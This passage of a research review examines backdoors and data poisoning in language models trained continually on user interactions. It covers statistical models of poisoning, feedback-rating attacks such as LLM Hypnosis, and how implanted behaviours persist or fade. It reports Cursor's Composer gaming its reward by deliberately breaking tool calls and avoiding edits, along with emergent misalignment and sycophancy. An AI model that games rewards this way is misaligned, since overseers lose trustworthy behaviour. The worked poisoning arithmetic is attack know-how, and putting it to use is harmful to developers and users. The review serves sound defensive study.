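Clarke and colleagues turn this reasoning into a simple statistical model. Suppose the poisoned examples show a trait of size θ and the clean ones show none. The student model attributes an amount *T* of the trait to the task (continuing number lists, say) and an amount *G* to the trigger. It therefore predicts *T* + *G* for poisoned examples, which have both the task and the trigger, and *T* for clean examples, which have only the task.

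Training then looks for the *T* and *G* that minimize

$$n_p(\theta - T - G)^2 + q\,n_c\,T^2 + a\,T^2 + c\,G^2$$

Here *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same kind of prompt). The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model. They have the same effect as adding *a* examples with only the task and *c* examples with only the trigger, none of which show the trait.

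The key assumption is that *a* is much smaller than *c*. The task shapes the entire prompt and response, while the trigger is a single name. Tying a trait to the task therefore takes a smaller change in the weights than tying it to the name.

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to *G* and *T* are both zero, which gives two conditions:

$$n_p(\theta - T - G) = cG, \qquad n_p(\theta - T - G) = (a + q\,n_c)\,T$$

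The first means that the unexplained part of the trait, θ − *T* − *G*, equals (*c*/*n_p*)*G*. Together they mean that *T* equals *cG*/(*a* + *q n_c*). Since θ is the sum of *G*, *T* and the unexplained part,

$$\theta = G\left(1 + \frac{c}{n_p} + \frac{c}{a + q\,n_c}\right)$$

Ordinary chat prompts don't contain the number task, so only *G* matters when someone talks to the model. The share of the trait that appears there with the trigger is *L* = *G*/θ:

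$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration, without fitting them to the data. With *q* = 1, the trait then divides up as follows:

| Poisoned | Clean | Attributed to task | Attributed to trigger (*L*) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 76% | 23% |
| 500 | 100,000 | below 1% | 25% | 75% |

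In the first row, the student has learned something from the poison but has associated it with number lists, where nobody will notice it. The clean lists penalize that association and shift most of the trait to the name. But even with unlimited clean data, *L* can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n_p*), so the last row stays at 25%.

The model also predicts that, in a training set of fixed size, *L* is highest at an intermediate poison rate of no more than 50%. In sets of 30,000 number lists, the share of German answers peaked at a poison rate of 30% in one group of runs and 35% in another, and fell to 0% when all the lists were poisoned.

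The trained models' internal activations support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far each student's activations had moved from those of the original Qwen3-8B in the direction that an instruction to speak German moves them. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 units for prompts with the trigger name and 51 for prompts with other names, too small to change the language of its answers. In a student trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the shift was 600 units with the trigger name, and with other names the activations moved in an almost unrelated direction. This is the most direct test of the mechanism so far, but the main comparison covers only two students.

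Some results don't fit the formula. It predicts that no amount of poison alone teaches the trait, but Gemma learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. Gemma also never learned the trait with the plain gradient update rule, but did with AdamW, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The formula doesn't include the optimizer, so it can't account for this difference.

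### Where the effect stops

The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists produced no German. With 500, German appeared in 18% of its answers to prompts with the trigger name by the end of training, and with 1,500 it appeared in 70%. Gemma needed a few thousand poisoned examples in a set of 30,000.

The clean data also has to resemble the poison. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, German answers fell to 0%, and such instructions had almost no effect in the bird-name experiment. Replacing only half the clean lists weakened the effect without removing it. The resemblance mattered less in the reward-hacking experiment. With general instructions as the clean data, 9.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6.7% from poison alone and 15.7% from closely matching data. Math problems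 gave 6.0%, so they did not strengthen the effect.

Too much clean data can weaken the effect again. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 poisoned lists mixed with clean ones, in batches of 128. With 25,000 or 50,000 clean lists, each batch held more than one poisoned list on average, and the share of German answers peaked between 10% and 24% in each run. With 200,000 clean lists, the average fell to about a third of a poisoned list per batch, and the two runs peaked at 0% and 2%. Smaller batches also weakened the effect, even though they meant more training steps.

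This seems to contradict the pretraining results. Souly and colleagues' attack worked on their largest model, which was trained on only about one poisoned document per billion tokens. If its batches were the size of Pythia's, about two million tokens, only one batch in 500 contained any poison. They also succeeded in fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. They used a batch size of one, so in the largest dataset fewer than one batch in a thousand was poisoned.

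The most likely explanation is that the poisons differ in strength. A document that turns into gibberish after the trigger shows the behavior directly, so a single training step on it pushes the weights strongly toward that behavior. A list of numbers carries only a faint trace of German, which many clean examples in the same batch could outweigh. Neither team tested this, but the bird-name runs are consistent with it. Their poisoned examples used obsolete names explicitly, and the effect was strong even with 600 of them among 20,000 clean ones, or about half a poisoned example per batch of 16 on average. The limit isn't strict even for number lists, since 1,500 poisoned lists still worked among 400,000 clean ones, at about half a list per batch.

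### What normal traffic contributes

A continual fine-tuning stream would supply much of this contrast automatically. For example, an attacker who plants records of coding sessions that mention a certain project doesn't have to write matching clean sessions, because other users produce them every day and the developer collects and trains on them.

In the runs most similar to a stream, Qwen3-8B saw each example only once. After training on 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists, it answered the trigger name in German 84% of the time, slightly more often than models trained for ten passes over a tenth of the data. The poison therefore works even when no example is repeated, as may be the case in a stream.

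But 50,000 records is a lot for one attacker, and a smaller number could run into the batch limit. If a service trains on ten million conversations a week and one in a hundred resembles the poison, it has 100,000 matching clean examples, as many as in the main experiment. With 5,000 poisoned records among the ten million, however, only about 6% of 128-record batches would contain one. At that rate, poison as faint as the number lists might well fail, though the pretraining results suggest that poison that openly demonstrates the behavior probably wouldn't.

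For open demonstrations, normal traffic mainly helps keep the backdoor hidden. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to leak credentials. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. In a large stream, clean records would nearly always outnumber poisoned ones.

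Clarke and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and in nearly all runs they trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all of Gemma's weights instead, the model learned to answer in German in all nine runs, but in six it later lost the behavior completely while still training on the same poisoned data. It is therefore hard to predict how the effect would develop over months of updates to a larger model. But the results do mean that a developer who tests suspicious records by training on them alone could find nothing wrong.

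### Conditional misalignment without an attacker

Benign data can also confine a behavior to certain contexts when nobody meant to hide it. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in benign data often leaves the misbehavior in place in contexts that resemble the harmful data, as it did on the fishing trip in their recipe experiment, even though the model seems cured. They call this conditional misalignment.

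In a second experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard general questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. When they used a system prompt to request answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 25.0%. Reducing the insecure code to 20% of the data lowered this rate only to 22.3%. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern at higher rates, 43.3% and 31.2%.

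Benign data weakened the misbehavior on average, but far less in the coding context than outside it. On some questions, misalignment was higher with a moderate share of insecure code than with a high one, and this pattern held when the researchers trained extra models to rule out chance.

The harmful data here is enough to misalign the model on its own, unlike in homeopathic learning. Clarke and colleagues reproduced this narrowing too. After fine-tuning on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 19% to 25% of general questions. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions lowered this to about the level of the model before fine-tuning. In other runs, they attached a meaningless tag to 6,000 examples of the bad advice and left it off the ordinary instructions. The model then gave misaligned answers 39% to 44% of the time when the tag was present and at most 3.6%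 of the time when it wasn't.

Something similar could happen by accident in a stream. Harmful records would probably be spread unevenly through the data. They might come from one faulty tool or one group of users, and whatever those records had in common could become the trigger.

A developer can even create the trigger while trying to prevent harm. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. The special prompt in the reward-hacking experiment was an inoculation prompt.

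Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on a dataset that gives GPT-4.1 the persona of a historical dictator. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as the dictator in 31% of answers. Seven of ten models trained with inoculation did so in at most 1% of answers when there was no system prompt. The rate was close to 100% when the inoculation instruction was present, and in some models an instruction that said the opposite also triggered the persona.

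## How user and agent interactions become weight updates, and who can influence them

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the poisoned examples and put them straight into the training set. Ordinary users of a deployed model can't do that. They can type prompts and react to answers, but the developer decides which records to keep, how to score them and whether to release the updated model. The damage an outsider can do depends on how the developer sets up these steps.

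### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor is a coding tool with its own agent, Composer, which edits files and runs commands for programmers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trained Composer on its customers' everyday use. RL is short for reinforcement learning. The model acts, each action earns a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. One cycle works like this:

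1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond, and the company collects billions of tokens of interactions.
3. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
4. The training system works out how to adjust all of the model's weights, and updates them.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own coding benchmark, to catch significant regressions.
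6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next cycle collects data from it.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new version several times a day. Cursor works this fast to train each checkpoint on data that the same checkpoint produced (on-policy data). Even then, the rewards are noisy and training needs large batches. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, changes too small to notice by reading individual sessions.

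It is unclear whether this training continues. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company in August 2026, and Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the product keeps its agent harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools. According to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report, existing sessions and other companies' models still work. The announcement it describes covers speed, memory use and computing capacity, but not live training.

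Cursor has kept training models. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* on the first model that SpaceX's AI unit had trained with Cursor. Cursor also credits the improvements in Composer 2.5 to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. None of this shows whether Cursor still uses live updates, so the five-hour cycle is best treated as a description of past training that may or may not still apply.

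### How a user's reaction becomes a reward

Cursor had already used live training for Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

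$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code. The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Under the simplified reward, an attacker could also make training favor bad suggestions by accepting them. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain insecure line of code 5% of the time. Its expected reward is then −0.20, so training suppresses it. If honest programmers see the line 1,000 times during a cycle, an attacker who accepts it every time it appears needs 267 acceptances to turn the average reward positive. If they see it only ten times, the attacker needs three.

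Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in a two-hour cycle, but the total hardly matters when the trigger is rare, as in supervised training. Only honest users who see the same suggestion in the same situation can offset the attacker's feedback. However, a real model doesn't learn each situation separately, and a positive average reward sets only the direction of the update, so three acceptances would probably have no measurable effect.

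### Learning from replies, tool outputs and purchases

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on whatever follows each action, such as the user's reply, the output of a command or an error message. These responses give the developer more information than the user's accepting or rejecting a suggestion, which provides very little. The system continues to serve users while it trains, and it deploys new weights at set points so that nobody has to wait.

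A separate judge model scores each action +1, −1 or 0, based on the action and what came next. It does this several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. The judge also determines whether the reply contains a useful correction. For example, if a user complains that the agent should have checked a file before editing it, the judge turns that complaint into a short hint.

The system then adds the hint to the original prompt and asks the same model how probable each token of its answer would be. With the hint, the model might give a probability of 0.60 to opening the file first, compared with 0.10 without it. Training pushes the model without the hint toward the probabilities it gives with the hint. The full loss is a weighted sum of this term and the ordinary reward term:

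$$L = w_{\text{RL}}\,L_{\text{reward}} + w_{\text{OPD}}\,L_{\text{hint}}$$

Rewards are available after every scored action. Hints are less frequent, but they give guidance on each token. Unlike a thumbs-down, they can also show the model what to do instead of only that something was wrong. This makes hints more useful to an honest user, and potentially to an attacker as well.

In tests with simulated users from different professions, Wang and colleagues' system adapted to each user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions. This shows that conversational feedback can change a model quickly, although simulated users are probably more consistent than real ones.

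Tool outputs give people who never use the agent a way to influence its training. When an agent opens a web page, the page's text is a tool output, and in a system like this it can reach the judge. Someone could write a page that causes the judge to reward a bad action or produce a particular hint. Taking several votes protects against random mistakes, but less so against such a page, because the judge reads the same text each time.

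In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to logs from deployed shopping agents. The researchers, from Renmin University and the Chinese retailer JD.com, selected sessions that ended in a purchase and rewarded the agent for ranking the purchased product near the top of its recommendations. With one correct product, the reward is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.50 for third. It keeps falling through tenth place and is zero below that.

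They then trained the agent on what customers wrote next. A language model sorted these messages into criticisms, missed requirements, plain rejections, comparisons and changes of topic, and discarded the changes of topic because they contain little information about the quality of the recommendation. The rest became guidance for individual tokens, much like the hints in OpenClaw-RL.

A purchase is harder to fake than a thumbs-up because it costs money, but a seller who buys their own products through the agent gets much of that money back. Sellers can also influence the product listings the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues show that real logs contain enough information to improve an agent, but a developer who uses them also has to decide how far to trust the people who produce them.

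### Who controls each step

The developer can restrict access at every step, so the limits below describe a typical cycle and not any one company.

| Step | Ordinary user | Web page or tool output | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the model | Chooses what to ask and how often | Appears when the agent opens it or runs the tool | Chooses which checkpoint users get |
| Log interactions | Supplies prompts, files and replies | Supplies text, results and error messages | Can add, change or delete records |
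| Assign rewards or labels | Rates, accepts, complains or buys | Can influence automatic scores and judge models | Can change the scoring rules or the judge's instructions |
| Update the weights | No direct control | No direct control | Can change the data mixture, the training settings or the weights |
| Test the checkpoint | Influences only live metrics, such as A/B results | Influences tests only if they use live pages or tools | Can see or change the tests and pass marks |
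| Deploy | Produces data for the next cycle | Appears in the next cycle's data | Can approve or replace the checkpoint |

The insider's column lists the most powers, and outsiders can sometimes acquire them. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, set in 2028, foreign intelligence officers trick an AI company's employees into giving up their credentials, which lets the officers see the company's data filters as an insider would.

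Developers may not always know what has entered their training data. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the August 2026 launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent. Nothing suggests that this case involved poisoning, but if staff had to investigate where data had gone, a developer could also struggle to trace a poisoned record to its source.

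Other attacks start before the interactions reach the developer. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies backdoors in agents' training data, which consists of traces, the records of an agent's actions and the results it received. One set of experiments added malicious traces directly to the data, and the attack succeeded almost every time even when they made up a very small share of it. The study also considers an attacker who compromises the environment where the developer collects traces, without touching the dataset. Someone who controls a web page or a tool is in a similar position.

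A developer can also inherit poison from datasets or model weights that someone else made. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause coding agents to run malicious code. Many developers start from weights that another organization trained. Composer 2.5, for instance, is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These developers have to vet the checkpoint they start from as well as the later updates.

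### Poisoning a model with ratings alone

Ordinary users have the least control, and there are good reasons to expect ratings to be a poor means of attack. Users can reward only what the model already says. If a model makes a certain false claim once in 1,000 answers, an attacker who rates 250 answers will probably never see it. Developers could also hope that many honest ratings would outweigh a few malicious ones. Earlier research suggested that feedback mostly changes a model's tone and style rather than its factual knowledge.

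Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that users can get around these limits. The attacker prompts the model to choose between a true statement and a false one, then rates the result to favor the false one. The model writes every answer, and the user supplies only prompts and ratings. After the developer trains on those ratings, the model is more likely to prefer the false statement, even in response to ordinary questions about the subject.

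The experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model with 7 billion weights, and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the loss is

$$L = 1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,(r - z)\big), \qquad r = \ln \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and *r* measures how much more probable the answer has become. *z* is the KL divergence of the new model from the old one on that prompt, β is a constant (0.1 in these experiments), and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training averages the loss over all the ratings.

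Before training, *r* and *z* are both zero, so every rating has a loss of 0.5. If an upvoted answer becomes twice as probable, *r* rises to 0.69 and, ignoring any change in *z*, the loss falls to 0.483. The formula doesn't include who gave the rating or whether the answer was true, so a malicious thumbs-up counts as much as an honest one.

Hilel and colleagues first tried to teach the model facts about things that don't exist, such as an invented jungle animal. They trained it on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were poisoned. In tests, the share of questions on which the model preferred the invented claims rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker's prompts also included the kind of question used in the test. The share reached 97% when the attacker could write the answers directly. Restricting the attacker to prompts and ratings therefore removed only a third to a half of the effect in this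 experiment.

They then tested false financial news, using four invented headlines about subjects such as Apple and the US Federal Reserve. They combined up to 1,000 poisoned ratings with up to 10,000 ordinary ones and ran each combination 240 times, 60 for each headline. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned ratings, the model preferred the false claim 75–87% of the time. That range can't cover every mixture, because the result for 1,000 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones was slightly lower:

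| Ordinary ratings | Without poison | With 1,000 poisoned ratings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% | 58 points |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 41 points |

Hilel and colleagues conclude that ordinary ratings do little to stop the attack. The attack still worked with five times as many ordinary ratings, but the increase was about 30% smaller. Dilution seems to matter more here than in the supervised experiments.

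The ordinary ratings may also have done unusually little to counteract the attack. They came from a dataset that Zephyr had already trained on, and Hilel and colleagues expected them to have little effect on the model. They were also unrelated to the false headlines. On a real service, many people would ask about Apple, and some would give a false answer a thumbs-down. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a subject that nobody else asks about.

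In a final experiment, the researchers used ratings to favor code that skips a standard security check. After training on 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned, the model preferred the insecure version 53% of the time, compared with 0–3% before. The researchers say that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to shift the model toward insecure code, but this run used 2,000. The experiment shows that the method extends beyond facts, but not how many poisoned ratings the code attack needs.

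All of these experiments used one model and a small number of claims. The first version of *LLM Hypnosis* tested only KTO, but a later version, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, reports that the effects also appear with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, so the weakness isn't specific to one loss function. Hilel and colleagues also point out that commercial services may already filter such ratings, but outsiders can't tell because the developers don't publish the details. Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute would at least force a single attacker to use more accounts.

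### What the two-option test measures

Hilel and colleagues gave the model a question and two possible answers, one true and one false, and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. They counted the attack as successful on that question if the false answer was more probable. An 85% success rate therefore means that the model assigned the false answer a higher probability on 85% of the questions, which is a weaker result than telling 85% of users that the false news was true.

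Suppose the model gives the true statement a probability of 0.0010 and the false one 0.0008. After training, the probabilities are 0.0010 and 0.0011. The test counts this as a success, although in an ordinary conversation the model would still hardly ever produce either sentence word for word. The test doesn't show whether the model would say something similar to the false statement more often or give a different answer altogether.

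The headline result also starts from a high baseline. Without any poisoned ratings, Zephyr preferred the false headlines 34% of the time on average, which Hilel and colleagues attribute to the weakness of a 7-billion-weight model. Guessing would give about 50%, so Zephyr was only moderately better than chance. A small change in probabilities could reverse its preference on many of these questions. The baselines for the invented entities and the insecure code were 5% or less, so those results are more convincing evidence that the ratings taught the model something new.

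The attack also differs from a backdoor in its aim. The researchers were trying to make the false claim spread from the attacker's odd prompts to everyone's normal questions, whereas an attacker planting a backdoor wants the behavior to stay tied to an input that other people don't use. The two still overlap, because the attack's effect is limited to a topic and a topic can be a trigger. Hilel and colleagues found that scores on a general-knowledge benchmark barely moved, but they did not measure near-trigger accuracy, such as whether the false news about Apple changed the model's answers about similar companies.

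In each run, the researchers collected the ratings, trained the model on them once and tested it. They didn't then release the poisoned model to new users and train it again on those users' reactions.

### Conditional behavior that nobody planted

Live training can also produce conditional behavior without an attacker. Composer calls tools to do things like read files or run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a negative reward.

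Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls, so they could not have rewarded those calls. The model probably learned to make broken calls because most genuine attempts at hard tasks failed and earned negative rewards, which made genuine attempts less probable. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so other actions had to become more probable, and broken calls were one of the few options that training never penalized.

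The model had a reason to break its tool calls on difficult tasks but to behave normally on most tasks. If success earns +1, failure −1 and a broken call 0, an attempt with a 90% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.8, so trying is better than breaking the call. An attempt with a 20% chance has an expected reward of −0.6, so breaking the call is better. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

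A similar flaw affected Composer's edits. Part of its reward depended on the code it wrote, so it could avoid a bad score by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is often right, but the reward never favored editing over asking. Without a correction, Composer would have made edits in far fewer of its responses. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

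Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways its developer didn't intend, is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulated test, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who want to finish their work will complain. This argument is reasonable for behavior that gets in users' way but much weaker for a backdoor, because the users who could complain rarely encounter the trigger, and the attacker will give the backdoored behavior good ratings.

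Broken tool calls also show how much power an insider has over the reward. Cursor unintentionally created a conditional behavior with a single rule about which examples to discard. An employee could introduce such a rule deliberately without writing any poisoned examples, and a search of the training data for malicious records would find nothing.

Hilel and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI disclosed that training on user feedback had unexpectedly made a version of GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The change affected ordinary conversations, so users noticed it. If the model had flattered only people who mentioned a particular company, most users would never have seen the problem, and those who did might have taken it for an isolated bad answer.

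### Evidence from a live stream

None of these experiments poisoned a model through repeated rounds of live use. Hilel and colleagues tested an attacker but updated the model only once. Cursor had real users and frequent updates, but the problems it describes arose without an attacker. OpenClaw-RL can update a model continuously from its interactions, but its personal-agent results come from simulated users who were trying to improve the model. The argument that someone could plant a backdoor through live use therefore combines results from different systems, and such an attack could fail for reasons that would not show up in any of them.

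The attack could fail because continual fine-tuning gives the developer more chances to stop it. A checkpoint has to pass tests before release, and honest users keep rating its answers afterwards. If the planted behavior appears too broadly, those users will penalize it, and the next update will make it less likely. On-policy training also limits an attacker to behavior they can get the current checkpoint to produce. A complicated sequence of malicious actions would be much harder to elicit than a false sentence.

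But a stream also gives an attacker advantages that the one-round experiments leave out. The attacker can check after every release whether the attack is working, and adjust it. With a new checkpoint every five hours, they could find out the same day. Once an update makes the planted behavior slightly more common, the attacker will also have more instances of it to reward in the next round.

Cursor's plans could increase the influence of individual users. Cursor expects agents to work longer before anyone checks the result, so each piece of feedback would cover more of the agent's work. It is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. A model trained on one organization's interactions has fewer honest users whose feedback can offset an attacker's, although that organization would probably know who all the users are.

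An attacker who contributes to a stream of training data can also spread poisoned records across many update cycles. Five records in each of fifty cycles add up to 250, which would take less than eleven days at Cursor's pace. Whether those records would have the same effect as 250 in one training run depends on how much of each small change survives later updates.

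## What later updates do to an implanted behavior

An attacker who adds five records to each of fifty updates relies on the effect of the first records lasting until the others arrive. None of the studies below poisoned a live stream this way, but several teams have changed when the poison appears within one training run or kept training a poisoned model on clean data. Their results show that the effects of small doses add up but also fade.

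### When the poison arrives

Souly and colleagues tested how the order of the training data affected the backdoor that made their Llama model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, they spread the poisoned examples evenly, put them all at the start or put them all at the end. Spreading them evenly worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well with 100 or more poisoned examples, but much worse when the learning rate fell toward zero over the run. Putting them at the start was mostly ineffective because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

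Attacks can succeed even when poisoned examples are spread evenly through training, which shows that small effects can accumulate. With 50 poisoned examples among 100,000, about 2,000 other examples separate each one from the next, yet the formula fitted to the Llama runs gives a success rate of 85%. In the largest pretraining runs, poisoned examples were about a billion tokens apart. These attacks would have failed if each poisoned example's effect had vanished before the next one arrived.

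Spreading the examples out also gives the attacker more optimizer steps, because a block of 20 poisoned examples and their 20 matching refusals fills little more than one batch of 32.

Twenty poisoned examples implanted the backdoor when they came at the start of training but not when they came at the end. The number of steps can't explain this difference, though, because both blocks took the same number. The block at the end should have worked at least as well, since no clean data followed it to weaken the backdoor. The clean training beforehand must have made the model harder to poison. Consistent with this, an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples when the model had first trained on a smaller clean dataset.

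This is path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the order of the examples as well as on which examples the model sees. Order can matter because the optimizer computes each gradient at the model's current weights, so the same poisoned example can change the weights differently depending on earlier training. Souly and colleagues suspect that clean fine-tuning moved the weights to a place from which the behavior was harder to learn, but they say they have no good explanation. The optimizer could also be responsible, since many optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

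The Pythia models didn't show this path dependence, since they learned the backdoor equally fast at every stage of pretraining that the researchers tested. But they trained on thousands of poisoned examples, and the Llama model also learned the backdoor at the end when there was enough poison, so the order may matter mainly when the amount of poison is near the threshold for learning the backdoor.

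An attacker who joins an established stream faces a model that has already had a lot of clean fine-tuning, similar to the model at the end of the Llama runs. A burst of 20 examples might then fail where 100 would succeed.

### How fast a backdoor fades

Souly and colleagues also trained a Pythia model on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps, or about a million examples. Its tendency to switch to German declined roughly logarithmically. Under logarithmic decay, a backdoor weakens as much between clean steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so one that fades noticeably in the first few updates could still be present much later.

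The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. Its accuracy on these phrases recovered quickly, while its response to the real trigger faded slowly. The first clean updates may therefore remove the accidental activations that would have revealed the backdoor.

The way poisoned and clean data were mixed during training also affected how long the backdoor lasted. Souly and colleagues compared three Pythia models that had learned the backdoor almost perfectly from different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches. Over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, the models lost the backdoor at different speeds. One model's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Three models are too few to establish which mixtures make a backdoor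 last longest, but they show that a high success rate right after training is a poor predictor of persistence.

Training directly against the planted behavior weakens it much faster. The researchers used two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned from 90 and 180 poisoned examples to switch to German. They fine-tuned these models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these corrective examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and at 100 its success rate was below 30% but not zero. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the success rate almost to zero.

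Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use an approximation that helps explain why corrective examples are so much more effective than other clean data. Let *L_b* be the model's loss on triggered prompts paired with the planted answer, so that a higher loss means a weaker backdoor. For one small step on clean data,

$$L_b(\theta - \eta\,g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\,(g_b \cdot g_c)$$

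where *g_b* is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and *g_c* is the gradient of the loss on the clean examples. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the step weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the step does almost nothing. A German question with an English answer probably opposes a language-switching backdoor strongly, while a question about cooking barely affects it. The approximation covers only a single step, since both gradients change as the model trains.

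Souly and colleagues could write corrective examples because they knew that the behavior they had planted was answering in German. They didn't need the trigger, which appears nowhere in the German questions. A developer who doesn't know whether a model leaks passwords, recommends a certain company or writes insecure code for one customer has no obvious examples to write.

Ordinary safety training might correct an implanted behavior by chance. It teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes them comply. Souly and colleagues recount that in a 2024 pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues, such backdoors mostly disappeared during later fine-tuning, whereas backdoors that produced gibberish survived. Refusal training may explain the difference, since routine training contains little that opposes gibberish after a rare phrase.

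### Removing a backdoor without knowing what it does

Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that a developer may not need to know the planted behavior. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models, each with several backdoors (up to eight). For one backdoor at a time, they trained the model for 20 steps on text in which ordinary text followed that backdoor's trigger.

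In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that made the model switch to German also removed one that made it switch to French, as did removing either of two backdoors that changed capitalization. A control run of the same length on ordinary text left the backdoors intact, so the extra clean training wasn't the cause. Two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others.

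All the triggers in these experiments were sequences of three uncommon words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore odd word sequences. That would offer little protection against a trigger such as a topic or a file path.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used more varied triggers, including places, languages and a formal writing style. They planted a backdoor in an agent built on Qwen3-8B, planted a second one, and then trained the model to ignore the second. They ran the first two steps in 115 combinations, and those steps alone erased the original backdoor in about 56% of cases. In the other cases, the original backdoor survived, weakened, or was rerouted so that its trigger set off the second backdoor's action.

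Training the model to ignore the second backdoor removed most of the original backdoors that remained. In 35 of the 40 runs that Huang and colleagues scored after this step, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5%. Developers can use this method without knowing the original trigger or behavior, but then they can't tell if it has failed. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of one treated model that behaved normally.

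Similar interactions could happen unintentionally in a stream of fine-tuning updates. A second attacker's backdoor, or a conditional behavior learned by accident, might erase an earlier backdoor or change what its trigger does.

### Successive rounds of fine-tuning

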